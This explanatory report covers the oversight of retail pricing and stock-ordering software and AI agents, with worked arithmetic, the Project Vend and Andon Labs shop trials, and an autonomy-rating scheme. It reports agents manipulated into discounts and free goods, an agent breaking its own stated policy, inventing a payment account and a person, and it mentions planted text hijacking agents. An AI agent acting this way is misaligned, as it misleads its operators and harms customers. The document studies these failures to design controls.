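# Overseeing AI agents that set retail prices and order stock

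## How machines set prices and order stock

Retail pricing software recommends the price of a product or sets it outright. Replenishment software works out what stock to buy from suppliers, how much and when. Companies have used algorithms to set prices for decades, according to the Associated Press' *Consumer Apprehension Grows as U.S. Retailers Adopt AI-Assisted Pricing Tools* (2026). Agents are newer, and are programs, usually built on a language model, that choose and carry out a series of actions through tools without a person directing each one. A tool here is any operation the software can call, such as looking up a stock level, emailing a supplier or writing a new price into a database.

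The arithmetic is easiest to follow on a single company. The example shop is an invented online retailer with these figures:

| Figure | Value |
|---|---|
| Products on sale | 20,000 |
| Average price | $25 |
| Average unit cost | $17 |
| Units sold a day | 6,000 |
| Price changes a day | 2,000 |
| Revenue a day (6,000 × $25) | $150,000 |
| Gross profit a day (6,000 × $8) | $48,000 |

Gross margin is the share of the price left after the retailer pays for the goods, which here is ($25 − $17) ÷ $25, or 32%. The retailer still has to pay for wages, rent and delivery out of that margin. The shop reprices a tenth of its range every day, which is faster than is usual in physical stores. Researchers who followed an American grocery chain found that about 4.5% of a store's prices changed on an average day, according to Coupons in the News' *Nothing to Fear Here* (2025).

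### From a decision to the checkout

Suppose a shop buys a kettle for $17 and sells it for $25, and the supplier raises the cost to $18. A person or a program sets a new price of $26, based on the new cost, last week's sales, the number of kettles in the warehouse, and prices collected from rivals' websites. The new price goes into the price record, the master database that supplies each product's price to the website, the checkout and, in a physical store, the shelf label. The website and the checkout use the recorded price without checking it, so if the record holds $2.60 instead of $26, the website shows $2.60 and the checkout charges that amount to everyone who buys a kettle.

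Grocery prices change mostly in response to ordinary data. UC San Diego's *New Research Debunks Fears of Supermarket Surge Pricing with Electronic Shelf Labels* describes a working paper by Robert Sanders, Ioannis Stamatopoulos and Robert Bray on 114 stores in four US states. In those stores, base prices followed wholesale costs and competitors' prices. Most short-term changes came from promotions, which manufacturers usually plan well in advance.

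Walmart puts people at two points on this path. Merchant teams at headquarters negotiate costs and set prices, as its US chief operating officer, Kieran Shanahan, explained in Modern Retail's *‘It’s not our approach’* (2026). Store employees then review the approved changes and push them to the shelf through a secure system, typically outside shopping hours, according to Walmart's *How the Shelf Got Smarter and Our Jobs Got Easier* (2026). A store manager can also lower a price for up to a few weeks in response to a nearby competitor, and stores can mark down food that is about to expire.

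### Shelf labels and the delay they remove

With paper tags, the slow part of a price change was the last step, replacing the label on the shelf. Shanahan described stores where employees had to make 2,000 to 3,000 price changes by swapping labels one at a time. An electronic shelf label is a small digital display on the shelf edge that takes its price from a central system, so employees don't have to change it by hand. Walmart, whose stores carry more than 120,000 items each, reports that updating prices once took several employees days and now takes minutes. Michigan Public (2024) reported that such labels can change a price as often as every ten seconds.

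Changing paper price tags by hand cost stores money, because they kept charging yesterday's price until an employee reached the shelf. But the delay also gave the employee a chance to notice that a $25 kettle was about to go on sale for $2.50. Nobody designed this check as a safeguard, and nobody knows how many errors it caught. Without it, a mistake spreads as fast as the system updates prices. James Lei, an online retailer, told Family Handyman that digital labels can quickly spread a wrong size or promotion across a store or even a region.

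Chains differ in how much they use this new speed. In the 114 American stores, the researchers looked for short, unexplained price rises, a sign of surge pricing. About one product in 20,000 showed them before the labels arrived, and the share rose by only 0.0006 percentage points afterwards. The overall frequency of price changes barely moved either, Coupons in the News reported. Texas McCombs' *Digital Labels Can Help Grocers Waste Less Food* describes larger increases at two European chains. A British chain that introduced labels for 940 perishable products changed prices 54% more often. A chain in the European Union that combined labels with barcodes carrying the expiry date changed prices 853% more often. The most likely explanation is that labels only make price changes easier, and that how often a retailer makes them depends on whether it also has data, such as expiry dates, that give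 it a reason to.

### From a stock level to a delivery

Ordering stock follows similar steps, but the last one is slower. The inputs are the rate of sale, the units on hand, the units already on order and the supplier's delivery time. The usual trigger for an order is stock falling to the reorder point, which equals expected sales during the delivery time plus a reserve. An average product in the example shop sells 0.3 units a day (6,000 ÷ 20,000), so with a ten-day delivery and a reserve of two units, its reorder point is 0.3 × 10 + 2 = 5 units.

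When a shop is down to five kettles, just enough to cover its reserve and sales until the next delivery, a person or program decides how many to buy and sends the supplier a purchase order, which commits the shop to a quantity and a price. The supplier replies with an advance shipping notice that lists what is on the way. Once the warehouse has counted the delivery, the stock record goes up and the website offers the kettles for sale. Guitar Center, an American chain of music shops, still deals with its suppliers through these two documents, according to its technology chief in Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants’ jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026).

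Software helps most with the forecast. Bob Eddy, the chief executive of the warehouse chain BJ's, said a good planner struggles to plan stock for both a store that sells $40 million a year and one that sells $200 million, while AI does it in ten seconds. TechTarget's *Vendors hawk everything AI; retailers take measured approach* (2026) reported the remark from a trade fair, where executives do not usually report error rates.

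Prices also affect orders, because a price cut speeds up sales and brings the stock down to its reorder point sooner. If the kettle goes on sale at $2.50 by mistake, the shop may sell out in an hour, and a replenishment program that treats the rush as real demand will order more kettles. The shop can correct the price in seconds, but the purchase order is a commitment to a supplier.

### Three kinds of system

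The simplest system is the repricer, a program that changes prices by fixed rules, such as staying one cent below the cheapest rival. Small sellers have had access to repricers for years. *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace* (Chen, Mislove and Wilson, 2016) examined the strategies of sellers who used them. Only 2% to 10% of Amazon's third-party sellers used repricers at the time, but they offered almost a third of the best-selling products available from third-party sellers, according to Northeastern University's *Northeastern researchers find that Amazon might not always be pitching you*. Amazon now provides its own repricer, with rules that follow a competitor's price and rules that respond to the seller's own sales (Amazon, *Automate pricing*).

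A repricer fails when it applies a sensible rule to bad data. If a rival lists the same kettle at $2.50 by mistake, the one-cent rule moves the shop's price to $2.49, and the shop loses $14.51 on every kettle it sells. Two repricers with the same rule can also undercut each other a cent at a time until they reach a price floor, the lowest price the system will accept for a product. A price ceiling is the highest price it will accept. Amazon's *Manage automated pricing rules with SP-API* tells developers that they must set these limits when they attach a product to a rule. When a repricer fails, the cause is easy to find because anyone can read the rule.

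A statistical model also estimates how customers will respond. It relies mainly on price elasticity, the percentage change in units sold divided by the percentage change in price. If the example shop raises all its prices by 4%, to an average of $26, and daily sales fall by 8%, from 6,000 units to 5,520, the elasticity is −2. The shop then makes a gross profit of $9 a unit, or $49,680 a day, up from $48,000. But if the true elasticity is −4, sales fall by 16%, to 5,040 units, and daily gross profit drops to $45,360. The price rise increases profit only if sales fall by less than about 11%, so the model has to predict the size of the fall.

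A statistical model can misjudge how customers respond to price, an error that a one-cent rule cannot make because it includes no estimate of their response. Stamatopoulos, in *Digital Shelf Labels*, calls these responses "notoriously difficult" to quantify. Part of the difficulty is that shops rarely change prices at random. If a shop cuts the price of kettles every November, it cannot easily use its sales records to separate the effect of the price from that of the season. One bad estimate can cause the model to misprice every product that shares it.

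Pricing models can also leave out relevant information. Novak (2026) reports in *Thrift Store Chain Starts Using AI to Price Items* that employees at the thrift chain Savers Value Village used to grade each garment for condition and quality. With the chain's new tool, employees identify only the brand, and the software sets a price based on the brand, the season and how quickly such goods sell. The chain expects more consistent prices, which is plausible, but a stained shirt and a clean one of the same brand would presumably now get the same price unless somebody intervenes.

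A language-model agent works from text as well as numbers. It can read a supplier's email, compare it with a rival's web page, look up the stock and then call the tool that changes a price. In Bengaluru, the manager of a dried-fruit shop has connected commercial agents to his inventory system, according to Financial Express' *AI gives kirana stores a pricing edge*. The agents track online prices and suggest lower ones that still protect a fixed margin. They also consider when the shop bought each batch and what it paid, so that older stock gets a deeper discount.

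An agent that reads text can make errors that the other systems cannot. Suppose the kettle's supplier writes that the new price is $204, meaning the price of a case of twelve. An agent that takes $204 as the cost of one kettle and adds the usual 32% margin will list it at $300. A stranger can also plant a sentence in an email or on a web page to make the agent cut a price, and language models do not reliably distinguish the information in a text from the commands in it. The agent also chooses which tool to call and on which products, so it can make a sound decision about one kettle but apply it to the whole kitchen department. It may act differently when given the same inbox twice, which makes faults harder to reproduce.

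Retailers can combine AI agents with pricing algorithms. BCG, a consultancy that promotes its own agents, recommends leaving the calculation to established algorithms. It also warns that weak algorithms fail faster when they are connected to agents.

### What retailers and shoppers gain

The most obvious benefit of automated pricing is that fewer prices are out of date. If every supplier charged $1 more per unit and the example shop took a week to respond, the delay could cost it as much as $42,000 in gross profit (6,000 units a day × $1 × 7 days). Outdated prices also hurt customers when costs have fallen, or when the shelf shows one price and the register charges another.

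Dynamic pricing (changing a product's price over time as demand, stock, costs or rivals' prices change) can reduce fresh food waste by marking products down in time. Sanders (2024), in *Dynamic Pricing and Organic Waste Bans*, built an economic model from one grocery chain's sales, cost and spoilage data for artisanal bread. In the model, dynamic pricing cut waste by 21% and left both the chain and its customers better off. This result is simulated and covers only one product category. Stamatopoulos makes a much stronger claim, that labels combined with inventory tracking can nearly eliminate food waste. Because the two results come from different settings and are far apart, the finding that waste falls deserves more trust than either estimate of how much. Stamatopoulos also cites work on Chinese data in which labels improved ordering by reducing last-minute purchasing and overtime.

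The main evidence of labour savings is Walmart's own claim that work that once took days now takes minutes. Savers told investors that gross profit grew about one percentage point faster in its pilot stores than in its other stores, with average prices the same or lower. Both companies have an interest in reporting good results, though neither claim is implausible.

### How far retailers have gone by late 2026

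Most of the large retailers on record use software that only makes recommendations. BCG reports that machine-learning price recommendations still go through several layers of review before anyone acts on them, and that most retailers have not started to build agents for merchandising. According to Financial Express, head-office staff at large Indian chains make and approve pricing decisions. The Bengaluru agents only suggest prices to a shopkeeper.

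Walmart is the most visible case, because its digital shelf labels would make unattended price changes easy. It had the labels in more than 4,300 stores by about the start of October 2026 and expected to have them in all its stores by the end of the year, according to company figures in Formosa Deportiva's *Walmart is using light-up digital shelf labels to help shoppers and employees*. Its executives say that prices change overnight and under human oversight. In its published answers to customers, Walmart repeatedly denies that prices change autonomously, as Modern Retail's *Walmart’s Shop to Light may hinder discovery, but it has its wins* notes. Walmart also denies in those answers that it uses personalised pricing, which means setting a price for a particular customer from data about that customer.

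Simple tools that act on their own are common. Amazon says its repricer adjusts prices around the clock, in near real time, within limits the seller sets. Among more advanced tools, the clearer examples deal with suppliers and stock. Pactum, which sells negotiation software, says on its website that Walmart has used its bots to extend payment terms across thousands of suppliers. Retail Dive reports that a Walmart executive said the company's supply-chain software finds and resolves problems without constant manual intervention. The first claim comes from a vendor and the second from a customer, and neither includes a count of mistakes. Agents that run a whole shop are still mainly experiments.

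Adoption figures also need careful reading. The consultancy Simon-Kucher surveyed more than 2,200 business leaders in 2025, and 28% said they used AI software for "real-time price optimization", the Associated Press reports. The respondents came from 39 industries, and the phrase covers both programs that change prices and programs that suggest changes to a manager. At the retail industry's big trade show in January 2026, more than a thousand exhibitors showed agents, but the retailers attending talked little about them, TechTarget found. Asa Farquhar of Relex Solutions told the Associated Press that price changes during the day are "exceedingly rare" in grocery and general merchandise. Relex sells retail planning software, so he had little commercial reason to play them down.

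Counts of price changes can also mislead when they omit the length of the tracking period or the number of products. Decodo, a data vendor, told the television station WCPO that it had recorded over 116,000 price changes at Amazon, 69% more than at the next retailer, but the figure came without either. The example shop, with its 20,000 products, would make 116,000 changes in 58 days.

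## Deciding what an agent may do alone

Most large retailers still have people approve what their software suggests, so the best evidence on agents that act alone comes from a few small shops that researchers opened as experiments. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI systems, ran or helped run all of them. It had already built Vending-Bench, a simulation in which language models manage a vending machine. In the real shops, an agent chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers, while people did the physical work.

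| Trial | Model | Starting money | Running time | Work left to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, phase one | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Undisclosed | About a month in spring 2025 | Restocking and supplying goods |
| Project Vend, phase two | Claude Sonnet 4.0, later 4.5 | Undisclosed | Several months, to December 2025 | Restocking, approving purchases, stopping bad deals |
| Andon Market, San Francisco | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $100,000 | Since April 2026 | Serving customers, employment matters |
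| Andon Café, Stockholm | Gemini 3.1 Pro, later GPT-5.5 | 300,000 kronor (about $28,000) | Since April 2026 | Making coffee, technical help |

### A fridge in an office

The first shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and a tablet for self-checkout, in the San Francisco office of the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how an agent running on the company's model, Claude, sold snacks and other goods to the staff. The agent could search the web, keep notes, talk to customers on the office messaging system and change prices at the checkout. It could also email Andon Labs, whose employees restocked the fridge and, without the agent's knowledge, acted as the wholesaler. Its instructions were to make a profit and keep its balance above zero.

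The shop lost money. The agent was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but it quoted prices without checking costs. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too, and the agent took its steepest loss by buying a large batch and selling them for less than it had paid. It also passed up easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind.

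Customers also persuaded the agent to give them discounts and free goods. It offered 25% off to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. In the example shop, a 25% discount would cut the average price from $25 to $18.75 and the gross profit on each unit from $8 to $1.75. If every customer got the discount, the shop would have to sell more than four times as many units to earn the same gross profit. When an employee questioned the policy, the agent announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

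For a time the agent told customers to send their payments to an account it had made up. A price floor would have prevented the sales below cost, but not this error. The agent also referred to a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and claimed it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic could not say what had triggered this episode. It attributed most of the commercial mistakes to poor tools and to the model's training as a helpful assistant, which made it too ready to grant requests.

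### Better tools and a supervising agent

Phase two loosely tested that explanation. Anthropic's December report on this phase, *Project Vend* (2025), lists newer models, revised instructions and new tools. The tools included a customer database, a web browser, an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost, and payment links that let the agent collect money before ordering. The business grew to four machines, two in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, although the agent still could not reliably make a profit on its most popular items.

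Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to a new procedure that required the agent to research the price and delivery date of a new product before quoting either. Prices rose and promised delivery times got longer, but the quotes were more realistic. A separate agent for custom clothing and gifts also did well, which Anthropic attributes partly to a clear division of work.

The supervising agent, which Anthropic called the CEO, was less useful. It set sales targets and approved or refused financial requests from the shopkeeping agent. After it arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A refund can cost far more than a discount. In the example shop, a 25% discount on an average $25 sale costs the shop $6.25, while a full refund to a customer who keeps the goods costs it $25. The supervisor refused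 more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many.

Anthropic thinks the business may have started making money despite the supervisor. The supervisor and the agent it oversaw ran on the same underlying model and shared many of its blind spots. They once spent a night exchanging messages about eternal transcendence, and neither objected to a contract that fixed the price of onions months ahead. A member of staff had to point out that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts. An approval step adds little protection if the approver tends to make the same mistakes as the agent it supervises.

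It is hard to say how much each change contributed, because Anthropic kept altering the system throughout the phase and ran no shop without the changes for comparison. The staff who shopped there had also begun to tire of pressing the agent for deals, which would have improved its results even if the agent had stayed the same.

Anthropic therefore put a machine in the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal* and let reporters try both the phase one and the phase two set-ups. The agent again had to order stock, set prices and make a profit. Reporters quickly manipulated it, according to *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (Retail Customer Experience, 2026), and Anthropic acknowledges that they found ways to get goods for free. Anthropic does not say how much the agent lost or how much better the newer set-up held out. The trial is still a useful corrective to the phase two results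 because the reporters had not yet lost interest in fooling the agent.

### A boutique in San Francisco

The next shop, Andon Market, opened to the public on 10 April 2026 in Cow Hollow, an expensive district of San Francisco, on a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026). Its agent, which Andon Labs named Luna, had a payment card, internet access, email, a phone line and the shop's security cameras. Stan (2026) reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna designed the brand, picked the stock, set prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. Fortune (2026) reported that Andon Labs' businesses use a lead agent with sub-agents for purchasing, customer messages and logistics.

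Most of the early failures concerned stock and staffing. The best known was an order for too many candles, reported in Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). The agent also ordered 1,000 disposable seat covers for the staff toilet, then put them on sale in the shop. Errors in the work schedule closed the shop for several days. The agent also planned too few staff for the weekend rush, and changed the plan only after a discussion with the team.

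The shop also had no price tags, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). The Shop! Association explains that the founders left them out on purpose, so that customers would have to pick up a telephone and ask the agent. The agent did choose the high prices, such as $10 for a bar of soap and $28 for a mug.

Reports disagree about the shop's early losses. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which retells a Bloomberg article, says the shop had lost about $13,000, while Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* says the agent had spent that amount. The agent estimated that the shop needed to earn around $500 a day to break even. Rent is about $247 a day and two full-time workers at $22 an hour cost about $251, which together use up the $500. The estimate can therefore be right only if the $500 is what remains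 after paying for the goods, which would take sales of about $1,560 a day at the example shop's 32% margin.

Stan reported that the shop had still not made a profit by August. t3n's *KI-Agentin als Chefin* (2026) also describes it as losing money, though its employees were content. In April, KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* had quoted the agent's forecast of a profit within three months, which the founders called unlikely.

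How much the agent, Luna, did alone is also in dispute. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post on the shop's blog, Luna claims to have approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, deals with artists and changes to the work schedule without a person approving them first. A language model's account of its own work is weak evidence, and people were involved in the one decision that reporters examined closely. An employee had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but had lost track of it. Staff at Andon Labs told it to search its notes for the policy and to consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Andon Labs formally employs all the workers and guarantees their pay, so a bad decision by Luna would lose the company money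 before it affected the workers' wages.

### A café in Stockholm

Andon Café opened in mid-April 2026 under an AI agent named Mona. Mona arranged electricity and internet, secured permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). It was much worse at ordering stock. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits for a café with a handful of employees, and on some days it missed the deadline for ordering bread. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the model's limited context window, the amount of text a language model can process at once. The agent no longer took old orders into account once they dropped out of that window.

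The agent running a Stockholm café made some errors because it didn't know the premises. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' report that the agent ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) reports that it also scheduled a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when nobody could let the driver in.

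The agent also signed a three-year, fixed-price electricity contract with Vattenfall, Vedomosti's *ИИ научился увольнять* (2026) reports, a less obvious mistake that may have cost more than the surplus eggs. It did not look for the cheapest supplier because many companies, unlike Vattenfall, asked for BankID, a Swedish digital identity that a program cannot hold. The staff could put the eggs on a shelf and stop ordering them, but the contract binds the café for its full term.

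By June the café's balance had fallen from 300,000 kronor (about $28,000) to 18,486, a loss of 94% in under three months. Sources differ on the sums. *Meet Mona*, an Associated Press report in Daily Sabah, put the original budget at just over $21,000. ynet's *הסיוט הגדול הגיע* reports that the café spent about $38,000 and took in $9,000 while the agent ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In all of these accounts, the business spent several times what it took in, though some of the spending was the ordinary cost of opening.

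After Andon Labs switched the agent to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it began ordering too little instead of too much, and it checked supplies down to the box. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* reports that the café was throwing away unsold pastries over the summer, so the agent stopped ordering pastries and fresh food altogether. In November the only food on sale was a wrapped chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature. Groups came in at lunchtime, asked for food and left. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days running the model costs at least as much as the café takes in.

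A limit on order size would have caught the gloves and the napkins but not the missing pastries. Excess stock is easy to see on the shelf, but a shop's accounts don't show the sales it loses by stocking too little.

### How much weight the trials can bear

These businesses were tiny. The supervising agent in Project Vend set a quarterly revenue target of $15,000, which the example shop reaches in less than two and a half hours. None of the agents managed a catalogue of thousands of products, so the trials contain no evidence on bulk price changes. Andon Labs also didn't run a similar shop under a human manager. New cafés and boutiques often lose money in their first months, so without that comparison nobody can tell how much of the loss the agent caused.

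The customers were unusual too, since Anthropic's employees and the reporters were trying to make the agent fail, and many visitors to Andon Market came because they had read about it. Ordinary customers would probably press for discounts less often. But a large online shop has so many customers that even a small share determined to get discounts could do damage, particularly if they told others what had worked.

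Andon Labs and Anthropic also benefit from publicity. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, saw no clear purpose for Andon Market except to market Andon Labs. Successes and funny failures both attract attention, so the bias could favor either. Early coverage included both. In May, PYMNTS published *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) three days after Landymore described the same café as on its way out of business.

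The failure rates in these shops are therefore weak evidence of how often agents would fail at a large retailer. The kinds of failure are better evidence, because they recurred in different places and with models from different companies. Agents lost track of earlier decisions in all three public or office businesses, and both Claude and Gemini agents bought goods the business could not use or sell at a profit. Newer models may make these mistakes less often, but a retailer would still be unwise to give an agent a power on the assumption that it will never make them.

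### Four ratings for each action

The following procedure is recommended practice, and none of the trials tested it. The retailer first lists every action the agent's tools allow, because a single judgment of the agent's trustworthiness would treat a price cut of a few cents the same as a three-year contract. The retailer then rates each action on four points.

The possible loss from an action is the most it could cost before somebody notices and stops it. If the agent can repeat the action, the estimate has to include the repeats. Unnecessary discount codes in the office shop cost a few dollars each, but the agent kept issuing them.

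How easily an action can be reversed depends on whether the retailer can undo it alone. The retailer can restore a price in seconds, but it needs a customer's cooperation to recover a refund and a supplier's to get out of a contract.

Speed of detection is how long it would take someone to notice a mistake, given the existing reports and alarms. The baristas saw the eggs as soon as they arrived. The food counter in Stockholm stayed empty from summer into November, although the staff and customers could see it, because noticing a mistake doesn't help unless someone with the authority to correct it finds out.

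The last factor is who would bear the harm. A retailer can decide how much risk to accept if it alone would be harmed, but customers who send money to an account the agent made up, or employees who lose shifts, have not agreed to that risk. Some harm to them is also hard to measure in dollars, so the rating should note whether money could repair it.

### Three levels of autonomy

The retailer uses these ratings to decide how much the agent may do alone. The dollar limits below are for the example shop and equal 10% and 1% of its daily gross profit of $48,000. These limits are a judgement, and a retailer with little cash in reserve should choose lower ones.

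| Level | What happens | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend only | The agent prepares the action, and nothing happens until a person approves it | The possible loss exceeds $4,800, or the action could do harm that money cannot repair |
| Act within hard limits | Software outside the agent checks the action against fixed limits; the agent carries it out if it passes, and a person decides if it does not | All actions that fit neither of the other levels |
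| Act with later review | The agent acts at once, and a person checks the record afterwards | The possible loss is under $480, the shop can undo the action by itself, would notice a mistake within a day and would bear the harm alone |

The last row includes slow detection and difficult reversal again, although they already increase the possible loss, because that loss is an estimate. If the shop has guessed too low, it can still afford a mistake that it can quickly find and undo, but it may not be able to afford one that it cannot undo.

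Unlike an instruction, a hard limit holds even when the agent ignores it. The office shop's agent said it would stop offering discounts and then resumed them, and Andon Market's agent lost track of a policy it had written. In phase two of Project Vend, by contrast, the agent had no access to a payment system, so a person had to look at every order and make the purchase, even when a customer had persuaded the agent to buy something. Instructions are still worth writing. The rule that the agent must research a price before quoting it seems to have improved ordinary decisions a good deal, but it did not limit how bad the worst decision could be.

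Limits can also change an action's rating. If an action is too risky because the agent could apply it to the whole catalogue, the retailer can restrict it to 50 products a day and rate it again. Such a limit reduces the possible loss, but it does not make a dismissal or a long contract easier to reverse.

### Four decisions in the example shop

| Action | Possible loss | Can the shop undo it? | When would it notice? | Who bears the harm? | Level |
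|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% markdown on one product | About $38 a day, even on a best seller | Yes | The same day | The shop | Act with later review |
| Repricing of the whole catalogue | $7,500 a day or far more | Only in part | Within minutes or after weeks | The shop and its customers | Recommend only |
| $40 refund | $40, multiplied by the number of refunds | Rarely | The same day, if someone checks | The shop, or a customer wrongly refused | Act within hard limits |
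| $20,000 stock order | $10,000 or more | Only if the supplier agrees | On delivery or later | The shop, and the supplier if the shop cancels | Recommend only |

A 3% markdown lowers the average price from $25 to $24.25. On a best seller that moves 50 units a day, an unjustified cut of that size costs the shop $37.50 a day. The shop can restore the price and has harmed nobody else, so a person can review the day's markdowns afterwards. Software outside the agent must calculate the percentage, because an agent that misplaces a decimal point may record a $2.50 price as a small markdown. The reviewer also needs to see the total change since a person last approved the price, because if the agent takes 3% off every day, each cut looks harmless, but on the thirteenth day the price falls to $16.83, below the item's cost of $17.

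Repricing the whole catalogue means changing 20,000 prices at once, ten times the shop's usual daily number. If the agent sets them all at a tenth of the right level, the shop loses $14.50 on each average unit. At the normal rate of 250 units an hour, losses would pass the $4,800 limit in about 80 minutes, and much sooner once bargain hunters started buying. Somebody would probably notice that error quickly, but prices that are all 5% too low look plausible and could last for weeks. At $1.25 a unit on 6,000 units a day, they would cost the shop $7,500 a day. Restoring the old prices would not settle the orders that customers had already placed.

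The agent should therefore only recommend such a change. The approver cannot read every price, which would take almost 56 hours at ten seconds each, but can judge the reason for the change, its effect on total revenue and margin, and a list of the largest increases and cuts. The software also has to recognise a rapid series of small changes as a repricing of the catalogue. Otherwise, the agent could make the same change one product at a time without approval.

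A $40 refund is small, but it uses up the gross profit on five average sales, and the shop will rarely get the money back. In Project Vend, refunds tripled under an agent whose job included financial discipline. Customers who learn that a certain story gets them a refund can also repeat it. The shop can let the agent refund up to the amount paid, once per order, with a daily total of $4,800. That total allows 120 refunds of $40 and keeps the worst day within the middle level. Requests that would exceed the total should go to a person, as should any refusal that a customer disputes, because the customer loses money if the agent wrongly refuses.

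An approver can learn very little from the amount of the stock order alone. The shop sells goods that cost it $102,000 every day (6,000 × $17), so $20,000 spread over the whole range replaces less than five hours of sales. Spent on a single average product, the same amount buys 1,176 units, which would last almost eleven years at 0.3 sales a day. If the shop had to clear them at half their cost, it would lose about $10,000. The supplier may refuse to cancel, and the shop may not discover the mistake until the delivery arrives. Approval is also practical at this size, because even if the shop bought everything in orders of $20,000, a person would see only about five a day. The agent can place smaller routine orders alone, within hard limits.

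### When the ratings change

The Stockholm café shows why a retailer should reconsider what an agent may do alone whenever it changes the model. Under Gemini, the main danger was buying too much. Limits based on those months would have restricted the agent's orders, but after the switch to GPT-5.5 there would have been no excessive orders to block. A clean record under one model is therefore a poor reason to give its successor the same freedom. For the first few weeks, the shop can let the new model only make recommendations and compare them with what the staff would have done.

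Decisions to stop doing something also need a rating. When the café's agent gave up fresh food, it sent no order and made no payment, so no check on transactions could have stopped it. The example shop could require a person's approval before the agent drops a product line or stops reordering a whole category. A later review is enough if the agent leaves out one slow-selling kettle for a week.

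## Limiting sudden bulk price changes

A bulk change is one action, or a rapid series of actions, that alters the prices of many products. Retailers need bulk changes for events such as a department-wide weekend sale, when a shop cuts thousands of prices on Friday night and restores them on Monday. But a program with a faulty calculation gets every price it sets wrong, so its error can affect many more products than an employee's mistyped price.

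### How one error reaches thousands of products

The simplest cause of a sudden bulk price change is a wrong unit. Suppose the price record stores prices in cents, but an agent writes them in dollars. It enters 25 for a $25 kettle, the website shows $0.25, and every other price the agent writes is wrong in the same way. A misplaced decimal point in a formula can similarly make many prices wrong by a factor of ten.

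An employee who checks only the average price could approve a bad cost file. Suppose a supplier sends a list of 5,000 costs in which one missing cell has moved all the later costs up a row. Most products then get the next product's cost, and a program that divides each cost by 0.68 to earn the usual 32% margin sets the wrong prices. The average price hardly changes, because nearly all the costs are real but matched to the wrong products.

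An agent that takes instructions in ordinary language can also misread them. If a manager writes "10% off kitchen this weekend" and the agent charges 10% *of* the old price, a $25 kettle sells for $2.50, and everything else in the department is also marked down by 90%. Current models would rarely misread an instruction this short. They are more likely to make mistakes when the manager is vague about, for example, which products count as kitchen goods or when the weekend ends.

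Prices can also run away when every input is correct, if two programs set their prices by each other's.

### The textbook that cost $23.7 million

In 2011 a biologist at Michael Eisen's laboratory in Berkeley tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Amazon listed used copies from $35.54 and two new copies, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* describes how Eisen checked the page for more than a week and worked out the rules the two sellers' programs were following.

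Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's. If bordeebook starts the day at price P, then:

- profnath moves to 0.9983 × P
- bordeebook moves to 1.270589 × 0.9983 × P, or about 1.268 × P
- after n days, bordeebook's price is P × 1.268ⁿ

A price that grows by 26.8% a day doubles about every three days. At that rate, bordeebook's price would take 51 days to climb from $135 to its peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, presumably because someone had noticed the prices.

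Both rules made commercial sense. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than the competition. Eisen suspects that bordeebook didn't have the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if an order came in, so it needed a price high enough to cover that purchase.

If one program sets its price to its rival's price times a, and the rival does the same with b, each round multiplies both prices by a × b. Prices rise exponentially when that product is greater than 1, fall towards zero when it is less than 1, and stay the same when it is exactly 1. Neither seller can tell from its own multiplier alone which will happen. Profnath's multiplier was below 1, but its price still rose into the millions.

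The same arithmetic can also drive prices down. If two shops each price a $25 kettle 1% below the other, every round multiplies the price by 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.9801. After 20 rounds the kettle sells for less than its $17 cost, and programs that update every minute reach that point in 20 minutes.

A price limit set by either seller is enough to end the loop. If bordeebook had capped its price at $200, the two prices would have settled at $200 for bordeebook's copy and $199.66 for profnath's.

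### An hour of penny prices

The textbook sellers probably lost nothing, since nobody is likely to have paid millions for the book. Loops and faults that push prices down cost sellers more, because customers buy at the low prices.

RepricerExpress was a tool that adjusted prices for independent sellers on Amazon's British site. Between 7 and 8 p.m. on 12 December 2014, it cut the prices of some of their goods to as little as a penny, according to Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014). One seller, the video games retailer Go2Games, had already shipped £10,990.78 worth of goods. Fortune (2014) reported losses of up to $30,000 per business.

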